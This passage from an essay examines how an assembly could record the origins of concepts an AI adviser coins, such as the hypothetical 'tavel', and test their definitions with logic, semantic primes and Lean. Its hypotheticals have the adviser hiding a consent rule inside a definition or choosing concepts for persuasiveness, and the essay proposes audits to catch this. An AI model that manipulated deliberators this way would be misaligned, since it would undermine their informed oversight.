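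A closer match comes from the maintenance of heating and cooling equipment. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) deals with sensor labels that mean different things on different machines. "DISCH" may refer to the discharge side of a mixing box on one air handler and to a spot beyond the heating coil on another. Each glossary entry therefore needs an expansion, a definition, the equipment and revision it applies to, the passage that authorises it, a version and an owner. Each decision would also store the glossary version it relied on, so that people can find the decisions to review if an entry is later corrected.

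An assembly could adopt nearly all of this. The scope field would help if the medical and legal committees came to use "tavel" differently, and the owner would be a person who has to answer complaints about the definition. But little of it exists yet. The working software handles one ambiguous sensor out of the 247 at an invented site, and it overwrites an argument when someone edits it twice. The permanent history is still a proposal, and Akhtar and Freeman haven't measured whether the system improves decisions.

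Professional terminologists, by contrast, have kept term databases for decades. Companies and public institutions use these databases to store approved terms, definitions and examples of use that an expert has checked. *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) argues that AI can draft the definitions, but that the tools should keep old versions and should not let an AI or a colleague change an entry without the terminologist's permission. San Martín also recommends that the terminologist analyse a term alone before seeing the AI's suggestion, because a first suggestion tends to narrow what people consider afterwards. Delegates could do the same by writing down their own ways of sorting the treatments before the adviser offers any.

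Two proposed deliberation systems, neither of which has been built, would keep fuller logs of who contributed what. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) specifies a system in which an AI drafts group statements and links every clause to the contributions behind it. Participants could ask what their contribution had influenced or why a clause was there. The answer would include a margin of error, such as "likely influenced by contributions 47 and 92, confidence 0.78 ± 0.09". *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026) proposes a shared workspace where one AI agent logs authorship and another keeps rival interpretations side by side until people choose between them.

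Zaghouani's links lead from the AI's text back to the participants, which is the opposite of the direction "tavel" needs. The design requires every clause to have at least one source among the participants' contributions. A clause built on the adviser's own concept would either fail that check or, more likely, be credited to the delegate whose remark sounded most like it.

### Concepts recombined from training data

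The adviser may have retrieved nothing before it coined "tavel". In that case, the ideas behind the term came from its training data, and filling in the sources field requires tools that trace a model's output back to that data.

Ideally such a tool would estimate how the output would change if the developers had removed a training example or given it a different weight, which is how *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines the task. The classic method, which Koh and Liang brought to machine learning in 2017, computes

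$$-\,\nabla \ell(\text{output})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\text{example})$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on a text, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. The gradients $\nabla\ell$ describe how that loss changes as the model's parameters change, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss over all the training data. A large negative result means giving the example more weight would have made the output more likely.

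$H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, and a large model has billions of parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found inverting $H$ intractable and instead searched for the training passages that most resembled the output. Such a search would return essays on brainwashing for "tavel" even if the model had learned nothing from them. *DataDignity* (2026) warns against treating a high-ranking document as the cause of an output. Researchers can check causes directly by retraining the model without the suspected examples, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

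In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start with a model's output and look for the training texts that influenced it. They train the model slightly towards that output, then slightly away from it, and see which training texts it gets better or worse at predicting. This method beat earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still call the general problem open.

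Another obstacle is that the developers of the most widely used commercial models don't publish their training data, so *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) had to rely mainly on the OLMo and Llama models. Attribution methods also capture different aspects of influence. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method gives the answer they want. An assembly should therefore choose its method before it sees any results.

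Even a perfect tool would only list the texts that made the word and its definition more likely. If the model combined small influences from thousands of texts, the ones at the top of the list would explain very little. The list also wouldn't show why the adviser offered this combination on 12 January. The most accurate entry available is often "No known source for the distinction itself".

### Concepts with more than one inventor

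Suppose a delegate had complained the day before that "the pill makes its own fans", and the adviser answered by generalising her half of the idea and naming it "tavel". *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) argues that "AI-generated" is hard to define when people and machines shape each other's contributions this way. Without defining the term, the record can list the remark as an entity, attribute it to the delegate, and enter "tavel" as derived from it.

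Software can already find some of these links in chat logs. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built CoTrace, which splits the goal of a conversation into small requirements and identifies who stated each one and whose earlier words led to it. In 638 real conversations, people did 75% to 89% of the work of setting goals, but the chatbots' share grew as the goals became more specific. Much of the chatbots' influence was indirect, as when a user got an idea for a new requirement from a draft. CoTrace was right more than 90% of the time in manual checks. Nine of the ten people who looked at its analysis of their own conversations noticed something about the collaboration that they had missed.

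CoTrace needs the conversation, and the finished text is a poor substitute when there isn't one. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on outlines of documents so that it would classify them by their ideas rather than their wording. The detector flagged 68% of the stories that people had written from an AI's outline, and 7% of the documents that an AI had written from a detailed human plan. These results are impressive, but the detector classifies whole documents and was trained on texts of at least 500 words.

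The origin of a single idea is harder to identify. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) tried to tell whether individual points in reviews of scientific papers came from a human, an AI or both. Their scores fell from about 90% to about 60% when they removed stylistic clues. When an AI expanded a reviewer's own criticisms into a full review, between 69% and 86% of the sentences mixed human and AI ideas, so mixed origins may well be normal.

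Detectors may not catch alien concepts. In Zou and colleagues' data, 83% of the AI's points were either generic to the field or already explicit in the paper. Rajendhran and colleagues found that their detector treats vague, all-purpose details as signs of AI. A strange and specific distinction has none of these features, so a detector might well attribute it to a human. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) also found that research proposals by pairs of people differ on average from proposals by a person and an AI, but overlap too much for anyone to classify a single proposal reliably.

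Independent reinvention is easier to record. PROV allows two entities to have the same value but different histories. W3C's example is the number 4, which one program gets by counting the letters in "abcd" and another by adding 3 and 1. If a delegate who has never heard of "tavel" arrives at the same distinction, she gets her own entry, with a link showing that both entries describe the same distinction. Her entry is useful because it suggests that the distinction doesn't depend on the adviser's peculiarities. But people often remember an AI's idea as their own, so she can't vouch for her own independence, and the record needs to show when each delegate first encountered the word.

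### Changes of meaning

Entities in PROV have fixed aspects, so the standard uses several entities to represent something that changes. A car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two entities, each a "specialization" of the car in general. Words change too, so each meaning of "tavel" gets its own entry under the general term, and every decision points to the meaning that was current at the time.

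This works when somebody revises the definition, as the assembly did on 3 February, but meanings usually drift without anyone editing the definition. Suppose that by April the delegates call a treatment a tavel if it contributed at all to the patient's approval of it. An antidepressant now qualifies, because by improving a patient's mood it can make her approve of it more, even if she would have approved anyway. A restriction that the assembly passed in February for memory-erasing drugs then seems to cover antidepressants too, while the glossary still shows version 2.

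An assembly could catch this by asking its delegates to classify the same dozen cases every month. If they start classifying the antidepressant differently, the meaning has changed, and the assembly can either log a version 3 or remind everyone of version 2.

### Categories without a new word

The hardest case to log contains no new term. Suppose the adviser sorts 2,000 letters from the public under the familiar headings "safety", "cost" and "patient satisfaction". The widower's daughter wrote that her father no longer recognises photographs of her mother, but her letter ends up under "patient satisfaction" because it mentions that he is happy. The heading shapes how her letter is read just as a new concept would, but neither requirement covers it because both apply only to new terms.

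Guan and Rieh write that when an AI groups material by theme, people may no longer see how it weighed conflicting evidence or what it left out. Zaghouani's system would also group contributions by similarity. Its recommended method produces a tree of groups within groups. The tree can be divided into four categories or forty, so the number of headings is a choice, even when a program makes it.

The remedy is to record a set of categories as a concept, with its own entry listing the instructions that produced it, the alternative groupings and the items that fitted badly. An assembly can't do this for every list the adviser produces, but it could for the groupings that set its agenda or summarise evidence before a vote.

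### The genetic fallacy

A philosopher may object that recording a concept's origin invites the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by where it came from instead of by its merits. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of the evidence, regardless of the daydream. Likewise, if "tavel" marks a real difference between patients, it does so no matter who thought of it.

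The objection is correct about merits, but a record can be useful without being evidence about merits. The reply goes as follows.

1. The adviser could have named many distinctions, and it named this one.
2. Its choice depended on its training, its instructions and the question in front of it.
3. Facts about these are therefore evidence about what it selected the concept for, such as accuracy, brevity or the power to win agreement.
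4. Delegates can't examine every distinction the adviser passed over. When they treat this one as important, they rely partly on its selection.
5. So the concept's origin bears on how far they should rely on that selection. It doesn't settle whether the concept is sound.

Probability makes the last step more exact. Call a concept sound if delegates who fully understood it would want their rules to draw the distinction. Let $S$ mean that a concept is sound and $N$ that the adviser named it. Then

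$$\frac{P(S\mid N)}{P(\text{not } S\mid N)} \;=\; \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(N\mid S)}{P(N\mid \text{not } S)}$$

If the adviser is three times as likely to name a sound concept as an unsound one, its naming "tavel" triples the odds that "tavel" is sound. If it selects purely for persuasiveness, and sound concepts are no more persuasive than others, the last fraction is 1 and its choice is no evidence either way. Learning that it selected this way therefore removes a reason to trust the concept but gives no reason to reject it. The origin is evidence against the concept only if the adviser is more likely to name unsound concepts than sound ones.

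The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which holds only for a time. Once delegates have thoroughly examined the distinction themselves, the adviser's choice adds nothing. With the definition in front of them, they can judge without any record whether the widower's approval differs from the migraine patient's. But they have probably never asked whether to organise the debate around "tavel" rather than, say, "treatment nobody can reverse". They are still taking the adviser's word on that, and the source matters when people take something on trust. W3C notes that data from a respected independent organisation may deserve more trust than data from a lobby group.

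The third premise is the weakest. One entry, with a purpose the adviser wrote itself, reveals little about what the adviser selects for, though a hundred entries reveal more.

### What each use of the record needs

Delegates might use the record to discount a concept, meaning to rely less on it because of its origin. To do this, they need the stated purpose and the alternatives when they first meet the word, since there is little evidence that a later explanation helps. They also need some idea of how good the adviser's past selections were, or they won't know how much to discount. People can reach very different judgments from the same information. In the CoTrace study, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants saw the same analysis of how a student had used a chatbot for an assignment. One changed the grade to 0 and the other left it at 100.

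Of the three uses, auditing has the best case. Auditors look for patterns across many concepts and judge the adviser, so the genetic fallacy doesn't arise, and no delegate has to weigh a word's origin in the middle of a debate. Suppose 31 of the 40 distinctions that the adviser named in a year made permissive rules easier to defend. The questions may have leaned that way, so the auditors need a comparison, such as the distinctions that other AI systems offer in response to the same questions. They also need every entry in the same format, including entries for concepts that the delegates rejected. Akhtar and Freeman plan something similar for their agents, counting whose arguments the human reviewers reject most often.

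An audit needs very little information about the delegates, which is useful because, as Zaghouani warns, detailed attribution may discourage people from speaking candidly. The entry for "tavel" could identify the adviser fully and refer to the woman who complained about the pill only as "a delegate".

Undoing a term's effects requires the most detailed record. Removing "tavel" from the glossary leaves clause 12 in force, so the assembly needs forward links from each version of the term to every decision that used it. Those links show which votes to reopen, but not how the votes would have gone without the word. For text that an AI drafted, Zaghouani proposes a removal test, in which the system rewrites the clause without a given contribution and measures the difference. He estimates that these tests would take 18 hours for a deliberation with 50,000 participants.

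Nobody can rerun a delegate's work from February in the same way. The nearest substitute is to give the same evidence and drafting task to a new panel that has never heard of "tavel". If the panel writes much the same clause, the word probably made little difference.

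## What counts as defining a new term in words people already had?

A provenance record shows delegates where "tavel" came from, but they also need to know what it means. Logicians have two standard tests for a definition. Eliminability requires that people can restate every sentence containing the new term in the old words. Conservativeness requires that the definition doesn't let them prove any claim in the old words that they couldn't prove before. Together the tests expose a rule that someone has disguised as part of a word's meaning. They don't expose slanted wording, and they don't settle which words count as old.

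### All of the meaning and nothing else

Belnap (1993), in *On Rigorous Definitions*, derives both tests from the idea that a definition explains what a word means. It should explain all of the meaning, so people must be able to do without the word wherever it occurs (eliminability). It should explain only the meaning, so it mustn't add any claim about the world. Belnap credits the theory to the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*, both tests are older. Gottlob Frege applied them in 1879, and eliminability goes back to Pascal and even to Porphyry in the third century.

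To state the tests exactly, let $L$ be the language people already had, $L^+$ be $L$ with the new term added, $T$ be the claims people already accept, and $D$ be the definition. The sign $\vdash$ means that the sentence on its right follows from the sentences on its left.

- Eliminability: for every sentence $B$ of $L^+$, there is a sentence $B'$ of $L$ such that $T, D \vdash B \leftrightarrow B'$.
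- Conservativeness: for every sentence $B$ of $L$, if $T, D \vdash B$, then $T \vdash B$.

In the case of "tavel", let $x$ stand for any medical treatment, since the assembly narrowed the term to treatments on 3 February. Let $A(x)$ mean that the patient approves of $x$ at every later time, and $W(x)$ that she would have approved of it even if she had never received it. The definition is then

$$\text{Tavel}(x) \;\leftrightarrow\; A(x) \wedge \neg W(x)$$

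The definition of "tavel" passes both tests. "No child should receive a tavel" becomes "No child should receive a treatment that the patient approves of at every later time but would not have approved of without receiving it." The long version is clumsy but means the same thing. Delegates can't use the definition to prove anything new about any treatment, because they could always have written out the long version.

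Suppose the adviser adds, as though it were part of the meaning, that a tavel needs no consent. A delegate can then argue as follows.

1. The widower approves of his drug for the rest of his life, and would not have approved of it without taking it.
2. So the drug is a tavel.
3. A tavel needs no consent.
4. So the drug needs no consent.

Steps 1 and 4 contain only old words, and before the adviser added the rule nobody could get from one to the other. With $C(x)$ for "$x$ needs consent", people can now derive

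$$\forall x\,\big(A(x)\wedge\neg W(x)\;\rightarrow\;\neg C(x)\big)$$

"A tavel needs no consent" is a sweeping claim about medical ethics. Delegates who would have disputed the claim in plain words might let it pass in this form because it sounds like an explanation of an unfamiliar term.

Belnap's own example has the same structure. A man tells his gang that everyone across Divider Street is a "noid", and that noids are born losers. If the gang didn't already believe that everyone there was a born loser, it now has that belief without an argument for it. Belnap calls it "bad manners" to hide a claim in a definition, and distinguishes concealed assertions from revealed ones. If the adviser openly proposed that lasting approval makes consent unnecessary, the delegates could see the claim and vote it down.

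The result of the test depends on $T$. If the gang had already despised the people across the street, "noid" would have added nothing. Delegates in an assembly seldom share all their beliefs, so one who thinks lasting approval can replace consent will find the adviser's rule harmless, while another finds it outrageous. It is safest to include in $T$ only what the assembly has formally adopted and undisputed facts.

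### Checking a definition in practice

An assembly could require a definition to begin "$x$ is a tavel if and only if" and continue with a description of $x$ in old words. For standard logic, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) reports that the requirement loses nothing essential, because every definition that passes both tests is equivalent to one in a form like this. People don't debate in standard logic, so in an assembly the form is a good habit but not a guarantee. A clerk who knew nothing about medicine could still check most of the form.

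One fault to look for is an unfinished comparison. Suppose a draft defines a tavel as "a treatment that the patient approves of more than before". One delegate takes "before" to mean before the treatment, and another takes it to mean before the diagnosis. If the patient's approval fell sharply at the diagnosis and then partly recovered, the drug is a tavel on the first reading but not on the second. In the encyclopedia's mathematical example, a definition counts $x$ as having a property if it lies between $y$ and 10, without specifying $y$, which leads to a contradiction.

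A name for a single thing needs an extra check, because using it assumes that the thing exists. Suppose the adviser defines the "settling day" of a treatment as the first day after which the patient's opinion of it never changes. A delegate could then infer that every patient's opinion eventually stops changing, a factual claim nobody has examined. According to the encyclopedia, a famous argument for God's existence has the same problem. It defines God as the being "than which nothing greater can be thought", but this definition is legitimate only if exactly one such being exists, so it can't help to prove that one does.

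Limiting "tavel" to medical treatments also needs care. If someone asks whether a religious conversion is a tavel, the assembly can rule the question out or stipulate that the answer is no. If it stipulates no, "No conversion is a tavel" becomes true only because of how the assembly handled a case it didn't care about. An outsider might still quote the sentence as a finding about religion.

Finally, the definition can't replace the word everywhere. Suppose the minutes record that half the delegates believe antidepressants are tavels. Those delegates may have misunderstood the word, so replacing it with its definition could misstate their belief. The minutes should keep the word the delegates used. Belnap argues that the standard theory doesn't allow replacement in sentences about what people think or have managed to show.

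### Words that carry an inference

The logician Arthur Prior invented "tonk", an extreme case of a word that violates conservativeness. It joins two sentences, as "and" does, and has two rules. Anyone who accepts a sentence may add "tonk" and any other sentence after it. Anyone who accepts a "tonk" sentence may assert its second half. So a delegate who accepts "The drug is safe" may infer "The drug is safe tonk the drug should be free", and from that "The drug should be free". Since the second half can be any sentence, people who accept the word can prove whatever they like.

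Estrada-González and Romero-Rodríguez (2025), in *How we learned to stop worrying and love tonk*, point out that the damage tonk does depends on what counts as a valid inference. Belnap conjectured that tonk might be less of a problem in a logic where people can't always chain inferences, and Cook proved this in 2005. But delegates who couldn't rely on chaining inferences could hardly debate, so the delegates' remedy is to refuse the word.

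Michael Dummett found a similar pattern in derogatory terms. His example was "Boche", an old insult for Germans. People apply it to anyone of German nationality and infer that the person is barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans. A speaker takes the step from nationality to cruelty by using the word, so no one has to argue for it.

The philosopher Robert Brandom explains why it is hard to oppose such a word while still using it. A critic can't say the word applies to no one, because there are Germans. Nor can she apply it to someone and deny that he is cruel, because that breaks the rules for its use. She has to refuse to use the word. A delegate would be in the same position with "tavel" if the consent rule were part of its meaning. She couldn't deny that the widower's drug is a tavel, or call it a tavel and still demand consent.

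Mühlebach (2021), in *Neopragmatist Inferentialism and the Meaning of Derogatory Terms*, defends and revises this account, but warns that spelling out the inferences often misses the point when a term is openly derogatory, because she thinks the word's force comes from a whole social practice around it. This suggests that the translation requirement works best early, before people notice the hidden inference. If "tavel" became an insult that people shouted at patients, defining it in a glossary probably wouldn't stop them.

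### Good concepts that fail the test

Brandom objects that if an assembly banned every term that fails conservativeness, it would also ban many valuable concepts. His example is temperature. Someone who has the concept can infer from the height of the mercury in one tube that the wax across the room will melt. The premise and the conclusion are both in old words, but people without the concept had no way to get from one to the other. Science often advances by adding inferences like this. Brandom thinks we should ask whether people ought to accept the inference, not whether they already do.

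I think he is right and the test is still worth running. A failure shows that a word brings a substantive commitment with it, but not that the commitment is bad. So when a term fails the translation requirement, people should separate the definition from the commitment and consider the commitment on its merits, rather than reject the term.

Urbain Le Verrier introduced "Vulcan" as the name of the planet responsible for certain astronomical anomalies, but there turned out to be no such planet. Belnap would likewise split this introduction into a claim that exactly one planet causes the anomalies and a definition that names this planet Vulcan. In the assembly, the definition of "tavel" would go into the glossary, and the sentence about consent would go on the agenda in its long form. A factual addition, such as "tavels tend to damage memory", would need evidence instead of a vote.

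The requirement is more demanding than it first appears because a term can gain new commitments after it is defined. Scientists kept finding new ways to measure temperature and new conclusions to draw from it, so nobody could have listed all its commitments when the concept was introduced. Someone therefore has to repeat the test whenever a delegate or the adviser attaches a new rule to an old term. If a definition passed in January, a consent rule added in June still needs its own test. Separating the definition from the commitment also assumes that somebody can state the commitment in old words and define the term completely, which isn't possible for every useful term.

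### Accurate definitions with a slant

The philosopher Charles Stevenson called it a "persuasive definition" when someone gives a familiar word a new factual meaning but keeps the feelings people attach to it. For example, a speaker might tell listeners who admire culture that "true culture" means imaginative sensitivity, not wide reading. If they accept this, they will start to admire different people.

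The redefinition of "consent" as lasting approval after the event likewise gives that approval the respect people have for consent. It also lets a delegate conclude that an existing law permitting treatment with consent allows doctors to treat a man who refused.

The two tests as the encyclopedia states them don't cover this case directly, because they assume the old language doesn't contain the term. An assembly can make them apply by treating the new meaning as a new word. *Semantics in the time of coronavirus* (Goddard and Wierzbicka, 2021) similarly uses "virus-1" for the thing people catch and "virus-2" for the pandemic, as in "before the virus". If the adviser had to write "consent-2", the existing law on consent would plainly not apply to it, and the derivation would fail.

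A coined word starts without feelings attached, but the wording of its definition can supply them. Compare two definitions of "tavel":

- A tavel is a treatment that wins a patient's lifelong approval, though she would never have come round to it otherwise.
- A tavel is a treatment that manufactures a patient's lifelong approval, which she would otherwise have withheld.

Both definitions pick out the same treatments as the original, but a delegate who read only the second would probably be more inclined to vote for a ban. "Manufactures" may seem to imply that the approval isn't genuine, but the writer can always reply that it only means "causes". On that reading, both definitions pass both tests. Belnap warns against confusing the logical role of a condition with how emotionally loaded its wording is, so an assembly needs a separate check for slant.

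One such check is to have delegates from opposing sides each write a definition and keep only the wording both accept. They would probably replace "wins" and "manufactures" with "brings about". The check helps less with thick concepts such as "cruel".

### Which words count as old?

Everyday language is the most natural base vocabulary because it is rich and nobody has to learn it. But delegates' everyday vocabularies differ, since a nurse uses "remission" as easily as a farmer uses "fallow". Even shared words are unclear in some cases. The definition of "tavel" uses "approve", and delegates may disagree about whether a patient who never thinks about her treatment approves of it.

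Everyday definitions can also be circular. Belnap's example is that a brother is a male sibling and a sibling is a brother or sister. Each definition is fine alone, but a newcomer who knows none of these words can't learn them from the two together. An assembly can prevent this by numbering its definitions and allowing each to use only base words and terms defined earlier.

Another option is to limit definitions to a controlled list of words. The Longman dictionary for learners of English explains its entries with about 2,000 common words. A program could flag anything outside such a list, which would catch "remission" and "autonomy" but not "wins", because slanted words are often common ones. A short list also makes the writer work harder. In *Goddard on Using "Minimal Language" to Talk About COVID-19*, the linguist Cliff Goddard recommends a small vocabulary of simple words for public communication,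 but admits that with complex ideas it can be hard to isolate the most important points and put them in the best order.

The most radical option is the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, a set of word meanings, called semantic primes, that its developers believe every human language can express. The philosopher Leibniz had imagined an "alphabet of human thoughts", made up of concepts that nobody can define in simpler ones. Wierzbicka (2021), in *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later*, recounts how she proposed 14 such concepts in 1972 and work on many more languages raised the number to 65 by 2014, where it has stayed. The 65 include "good", "bad", "think", "know", "because", "if", "not" and "body".

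A definition of "tavel" in these words might run:

Something can happen to someone that they always think afterwards was good to have happened to them. If it doesn't happen to them, they don't think it would be good if it did.

The definition is no longer slanted, because neither "wins" nor "manufactures" is on the list of primes. The only evaluative word left is "good", and it is part of what the patient thinks, not of how the definition describes her. But the definition has also lost some of the meaning. A man can think it good that something happened to him and still think the doctors had no right to do it, and he would hardly approve of the treatment. The definition needs more lines to exclude him. It also covers parenthood again, because the primes include no word for medical treatment. The method allows a few words more complex than the primes, such as "doctor", where they are needed.

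Definitions can draw fine distinctions, as Goddard and Wierzbicka's do between "ill" and "sick". They define both words in terms of something bad happening in a person's body. For "ill", this lasts for "some time, not a short time", and the person can't do some things she can do at other times. For "sick", she could know about it because she feels something bad in her body. Their definition of "virus" describes very small things that nobody can see, which can soon be in the bodies of other people nearby and can do harm. They deliberately give the everyday meaning and leave out the science, so a reader who knew only this definition couldn't explain why antibiotics don't work against viruses.

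Some linguists dispute that the 65 meanings are universal. Wierzbicka spends most of her paper answering the claim that Warlpiri, an Australian language, has no word for "part". She replies that its speakers can express the same meaning by saying that a body "has" a head, arms, legs and many other things. This dispute matters less for a national assembly, whose members need to share words only with one another, but it matters a great deal for a global constitutional convention like the one Forethought imagines. Wierzbicka argues that even "fairness" is specific to English-speaking cultures, so a debate that takes it for granted imposes one culture's concept on everyone else.

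### Definitions by language models

Specialists can take weeks or months to write one definition in semantic primes, which is far too slow for an assembly whose adviser coins a word every few days. In *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write the definitions. They generated more than 440,000 candidate definitions of English words with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored them automatically, and trained two small models on the best.

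The score depends partly on the choice of words. If a definition contains $p$ primes and $m$ other words with content of their own, out of $n$ words in all, it receives

$$10 \times \frac{p-m}{n}$$

The rest of the score measures accuracy. The researchers hid the target word in an ambiguous passage and asked other models to guess it, with and without the definition. A good definition makes the right guess much more probable. Deleting lines from the definition should also weaken this effect, since otherwise those lines weren't needed.

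On 149 test words, the larger of the two trained models scored 24.6 out of 100, compared with 22.9 for GPT-4o and 13.4 for ordinary dictionary definitions. In a blind ranking, definitions from the two trained models came first 46% of the time and GPT-4o's 28%. The trained models' definitions also survived translation better than dictionary definitions. When translated from English into Kinyarwanda and back, the larger model's definitions scored 55.6 on a standard measure of matching wording, and dictionary definitions scored 35.1. For Dzongkha, the scores were closer, at 23.3 and 19.6.

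However, dictionary definitions scored higher on accuracy, with 12.1 against 7.3 for the larger trained model. Baartmans and colleagues call this misleading, because dictionary definitions often use complex words or repeat the word they define. Repetition can't explain the whole gap. Only 10% of the dictionary definitions contained the target word, and even if those had all scored the maximum of 40, the rest would have averaged about 9, still above 7.3. The more likely explanation is that a richer vocabulary conveys more. An assembly that chooses the primes will get definitions that translate well and are hard to slant but are less precise.

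The models also made serious mistakes. The smaller trained model's definition of "rough" implied that rough things have no small things on their surface, when in fact they do. GPT-4o's definition of "hypothesis" didn't make clear that people accept or reject a hypothesis based on test results. Current models presumably make fewer such errors, but Baartmans and colleagues' advice that a person should check each definition before any authoritative use still seems sound.

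The accuracy test works for "rough" because the models have already been exposed to the word and can predict it in a passage. They couldn't predict a coined word such as "tavel" without earlier exposure to it. To test the definition of a coined word, the assembly would need to give it to a few people who have never heard the word and ask them to classify the widower's drug, the migraine cure and some harder cases.

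*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the primes inside four small language models and reports recovering them. It also reports that a model treated a definition in primes as interchangeable with the emotion word it defined. In one model, adjusting the internal activity linked to primes changed the emotion about three times as strongly as the best rival method. This is some evidence that language models can connect ordinary concepts to very simple ones. But people already have words for these emotions, and the models learned from human writing, so we can infer little about an alien concept from this result.

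### Lean, a working example

Lean, a program mathematicians use to verify every step of a proof, enforces something like the translation requirement. A definition in Lean gives a name to an expression built from earlier names, and Lean can replace the name with that expression. Users introduce basic types, such as the natural numbers, through rules of construction instead, which Lean also checks. To assume something without proof, a user has to declare it with a separate command, `axiom`.

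The argument about the widower's drug takes a few lines:

```
axiom Treatment : Type
axiom ApprovesEverAfter : Treatment → Prop
axiom WouldApproveAnyway : Treatment → Prop
axiom NeedsConsent : Treatment → Prop
axiom widowersDrug : Treatment

def Tavel (x : Treatment) : Prop :=
  ApprovesEverAfter x ∧ ¬ WouldApproveAnyway x

axiom tavel_rule : ∀ x, Tavel x → ¬ NeedsConsent x

theorem no_consent_needed
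    (h : ApprovesEverAfter widowersDrug ∧
         ¬ WouldApproveAnyway widowersDrug) :
    ¬ NeedsConsent widowersDrug :=
  tavel_rule widowersDrug h

#print axioms no_consent_needed
```

The first five lines declare the old words, which Lean leaves undefined. The last line makes Lean list everything the proof assumes, which is the five old words and `tavel_rule`. `Tavel` isn't on the list because it is a definition, not an assumption. So the adviser can't hide the consent rule in the meaning of the word. An assembly could ask for a similar list under every draft clause, showing which contested rules the clause relies on.

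Lean doesn't check that a definition matches what its author meant. Suppose an AI system writes the definition of `Tavel` with "→" (if–then) in place of "∧" (and). An if–then statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so every treatment that a patient comes to regret would be a tavel. Lean would accept this definition, and the list of assumptions wouldn't reveal the mistake. Even correct definitions can surprise a reader. Lean's standard library defines division by zero to give zero, which is one of the encyclopedia's ways of handling cases nobody cares about. "1/0 = 0" is therefore a theorem in Lean, but only because the library defines division this way.

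This matters more now that AI systems write proofs that few people will read in full. Readers can let Lean check the proof, but they still have to read the theorem and the definitions behind it. Otherwise, they know that Lean accepted a proof but not what the proof shows. An AI that also writes the definitions has more room to get this wrong, because Lean rejects false steps but not badly chosen definitions.

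A reader who follows the definitions back eventually reaches words that are not defined. Lean treats `ApprovesEverAfter` only as a label and would accept the same proof if someone replaced every name in it with nonsense. People who know what approval is have to judge whether the widower really approves of his drug.

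## Can every useful new concept be defined in older words?

"Tavel" has a complete definition in older words, but some useful concepts don't. Some can be defined only by a rule that settles certain cases and leaves the rest open. Some terms make sense only as a group and have to be defined together. There may also be concepts, including some that AI systems use, that people can learn only from examples. Philosophers of science worked out most of this in the twentieth century, when they tried to define the vocabulary of physics and chemistry in words for things anyone can observe.

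### Soluble things that never get wet

In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to define "soluble" by an observable test. Let $P(x)$ mean that someone puts $x$ in water, and $D(x)$ that $x$ dissolves. The obvious definition is

$$\text{Soluble}(x) \leftrightarrow \big(P(x) \rightarrow D(x)\big)$$

But an if–then statement with a false first half counts as true, so a wooden match that burned up without ever touching water would be soluble. Replacing "if–then" with "and" doesn't help, because then a sugar lump that someone eats dry counts as insoluble. Carnap's solution was to apply the definition only to things that undergo the test:

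$$P(x) \rightarrow \big(\text{Soluble}(x) \leftrightarrow D(x)\big)$$

This is a partial definition, which fixes when a term applies in some cases and leaves others open. It determines whether something is soluble only when that thing is in water. It fails the test of eliminability because nobody can use it to restate "The burned match was soluble" in the older words.

People can still reason with such a term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) describes a method that considers every way of extending the term to the cases its definition leaves open. A sentence is true if it is true under every extension, false if it is false under every extension, and indeterminate otherwise. For example, "The burned match was soluble" is indeterminate, but "The burned match either was or wasn't soluble" is true.

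A second test can settle more cases, but it may bring in a factual claim. Suppose people add that a thing is soluble if and only if other samples of the same stuff dissolve in water. Both tests apply to a lump of sugar in a glass, and together they imply that samples of the same stuff behave alike. That is a claim about the world, so the pair of tests fails conservativeness, even though each test seemed only to explain a word.

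The problem is easier to solve in English, which has the word "would". Carnap's logic had no equivalent. "Soluble" means roughly "would dissolve if someone put it in water", with an exception for water that already holds all the sugar it can. The delegates' definition of "tavel" also depends on "would", because a treatment is a tavel only if the patient would not have approved of it without receiving it.

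The word "would" completes the definition but doesn't make the cases any easier to settle. Researchers can observe whether someone approves of the drug without having taken it only in people who haven't taken it, and the assembly wants to know about people who have. If a delegate insisted on defining "tavel" by tests alone, the definition would be partial and wouldn't decide the case of any treated patient. Researchers can compare treated patients with untreated ones to estimate how many would have approved anyway, but no comparison can settle the widower's case.

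### The theoretician's dilemma

Perhaps people can do without a term that nobody can fully define. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, examined an argument that people can always do without such terms.

He first explained why scientists want new terms. The rule "Wood floats on water; iron sinks in it" has exceptions, because some wood sinks and a hollow iron ball can float. Scientists get a better law by introducing specific gravity, a body's weight divided by its volume. A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. This law covers the heavy wood, the hollow ball, and every other solid and liquid.

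"Specific gravity" can be defined completely in words for observable things, but terms such as "electron" are harder to define this way. Some have argued that science could do without such terms.

1. Theoretical terms exist to connect observations with one another.
2. If a term fails to do this, it is unnecessary.
3. If it succeeds, it leads from some observations to others, and a law could connect those observations directly.
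4. So the term is unnecessary either way.

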